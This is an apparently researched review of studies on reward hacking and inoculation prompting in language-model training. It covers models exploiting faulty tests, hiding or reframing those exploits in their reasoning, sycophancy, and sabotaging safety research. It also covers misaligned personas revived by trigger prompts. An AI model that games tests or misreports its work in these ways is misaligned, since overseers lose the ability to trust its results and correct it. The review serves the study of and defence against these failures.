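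All four models learned to exploit the tests. Their pass rates rose on those tests but stayed near zero on a stricter checker that blocked the exploits. Prohibiting the exploits in the prompt delayed and reduced their use but did not prevent it. With these prohibitions, the models' reasoning often left out the exploit or presented it as a safeguard. One model could still identify the exploits as reward hacking when asked, but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

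This is what we would expect from the selection example. Honest work almost never earned the reward on these problems, so an exploit had a large advantage whenever a model tried one. A prohibition can make the first attempts rarer, but it doesn't change the reward they receive. The prompts also worked against their own prohibitions by explaining the exploits to the models.

### Inoculation prompting

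If models tend to learn the rewarded behaviour even when an instruction contradicts it, developers can instead make the instruction agree with the reward. In inoculation prompting, developers request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and leave the request out when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions the same way. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and left it out of the test prompts, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. Every training answer had both traits, so the added sentence determined which one the model kept.

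Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a shortcut more directly. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. The inoculation prompts described the shortcut, for example, "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts that described a false pattern, about food or shoe size, did much worse.

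In another experiment by Wichers and colleagues, users proposed solutions to maths problems and were always right, so a model could learn either to recognise correct solutions or to agree with the user. Most prompts that told the model during training that the user was correct made it less likely to accept wrong solutions later. In a third experiment, they trained the model on programs that hard-coded the answer to the one test it could see. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, although every training example was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples.

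### Why asking for a behaviour might suppress it

Tan and colleagues propose that the request makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for the model to learn as a general habit. The learning signal for classifiers gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose a model hard-codes an answer 2% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 80% of the time when asked to. If every training answer is hard-coded, the signal towards hard-coding starts at 0.98 under the ordinary prompt but only 0.20 with the request. The request corresponds to the noise in Kamin's blocking experiment.

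Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that "You are Bob" goes with Spanish and "You are Alice" goes with capitals. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with one of these sentences as the prompt. The sentence about Bob suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did, but the sentence about Alice had a weaker effect on capitals. Neither sentence mentions language or capitals, so each could work only through what the model had learned about the name.

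Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. Developers can use this pattern to choose a prompt. But in the hard-coding test, none of the prompts produced any hacking in the original model, and some still suppressed it well after training. A weaker learning signal can't explain why those prompts worked, because the hacks were as unlikely with a prompt requesting them as without one.

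A second explanation is that inoculation creates a new pair of rules that both fit the training data. If every prompt requests Spanish, the model could learn either "always use Spanish" or "use Spanish when told to". Pretraining and instruction training may make the conditional rule easier to learn. This would also explain why irrelevant instructions did so badly in the tests by Wichers and colleagues, since such instructions offer no sensible condition for the behaviour. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to training under any fixed prompt.

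### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both 2025 papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the training answers stay the same regardless of the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers during training, so a prompt that requests exploits also produces more of them. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models trained with an inoculation prompt exploited a loophole on nearly 100% of training attempts, but they almost stopped once the researchers removed the prompt.

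The results in *Steering RL training* were much less consistent. A small model was trained on programming problems in which it could replace the function that checked its code. Before training, it replaced the function, or tried to, on 0.09% of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised successful exploitation to about 79%. With inoculation, the model rarely exploited the loophole at test time in some runs, but almost always did in others. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, so developers would need to know about it to use that prompt. This prompt also reduced coding performance the most. Penalising every exploit found by a perfect monitor kept exploitation near zero without reducing coding performance in this way. Inoculation is therefore most useful when developers can't detect exploits reliably.

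MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, asked whether models that learn to exploit tests also misbehave in other ways. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models trained with reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When a system prompt during training presented exploitation as acceptable, the models still exploited the tests but did not develop the broader misbehaviour. This was the most reliable remedy the researchers tried, though they did not examine how often the models would exploit tests once the prompt was removed. Anthropic has since used this technique, called inoculation, in training Claude Opus 4.6.

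Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The system prompt hinted at the available exploits. In some runs it also included one of Anthropic's statements, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." They combined ten measures of misbehaviour into a score from 0 to 1. One measure came from a scenario in which the model, working as a trading assistant, could frame a colleague for breaking the law.

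| Training | Exploits tests by the end | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tests, no inoculation | About 100% | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| Exploitable tests, inoculation prompt | Yes | About the same as for models that never learned to exploit |
| Approving documents first, then exploitable tests | About 100% | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

The models still satisfied the faulty tests when given the prompt, but the prompt changed what else they learned from doing so. However, Golechha and colleagues, in another replication, found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested.

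The last row of the table shows an attempt to convey the same message before reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but it ended up more misaligned than models without inoculation. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views led models to adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

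### Exact wording and hidden triggers

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how well it works. In the sycophancy test by Wichers and colleagues, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning "malice" worked better than prompts that mentioned only being "evil".

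If the model has learned a conditional rule, the unwanted behaviour should return when the condition does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on harmful advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." A 7-billion-parameter model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

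A user who types that prompt is requesting bad behavior, but harmless prompts can have a similar effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used the same sentence to inoculate GPT-4.1 during training on insecure code. The model later gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. The inoculation prompt raised the inoculated models' rate to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

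A model trained with a fixed prompt could attach the behaviour to the prompt's meaning, to some of its words, or to its general form, and the training data don't distinguish between these. Kwon and colleagues found that a prompt was more likely to bring back the behaviour if it put the model into an internal state similar to those during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. These are correlations, so they don't establish that the internal state causes the behaviour to return.

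Training a model on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. Under the exact training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. When trained on its own answers, it no longer gave misaligned answers under harmless or opposite prompts. But this method did not help Qwen3-32B.

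Another remedy is to add separating examples, in which the prompt doesn't request the behaviour and the answer doesn't show it. Africa and Holmes added such examples and used an invented word as the request. They removed the word from the model's vocabulary before release so users couldn't type it. On their main tasks, an English inoculation prompt had revived misalignment in 12% to 32% of answers. With the invented word, the English prompt revived it in at most 8%. The method also worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy and harassment.

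### The reasoning behind a rewarded answer

Azarbal and colleagues introduced recontextualization in 2025. In this method, a policy generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then pairs those answers with a prompt that permits misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues describe it as an effective way to reduce the exploitation of faulty rewards in reinforcement learning.

Changing the prompts in the opposite direction can make a model worse, even if every training answer is honest. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass every test, if necessary by writing a special case for the incorrect one. The model wrote such special cases 28% of the time. The researchers discarded those answers, checked the rest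 by hand, and kept 146 honest ones. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers without the system prompt.

| | Prompt when writing answers | Prompt in training | Later misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recontextualization | Discourages it | Permits it | Falls |
| Honest answers, prompt kept | Encourages it | Encourages it | Falls |
| Honest answers, prompt removed | Encourages it | Neutral | Rises |

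The second and third rows use the same answers, so the difference comes from the prompt. The reasoning before each answer likely explains it. Half of these reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered working around the incorrect tests but then wrote a correct function. The prompt makes such thoughts a response to an instruction, so training without it teaches the model to have them unprompted.

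When the researchers trained other models on the same answers, exploitation rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already exploited tests often. Honest outcomes seem to reduce exploitation while suspicious reasoning increases it, and the honest outcomes seem to matter more for a model that already cheats often. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more exploitation than keeping it.

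The researchers also report that training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much exploitation as training on dishonest answers with it. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading, because the prompt gives the model a reason for the dishonest answers and so in effect acts as an inoculation prompt. The experiment covered one kind of coding task and used supervised fine-tuning. The researchers did not train on the answers with the reasoning removed, which would test their explanation more directly.

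*Steering RL training* found a smaller effect of the same kind in reinforcement learning. When a perfect monitor removed every successful exploit from the training data, exploitation still rose slightly, to 0.9%. The monitor had let through correct programs that also tried to replace the checking function, and these attempts became more common during training. Penalising the exploits instead of removing them kept the rate near zero.
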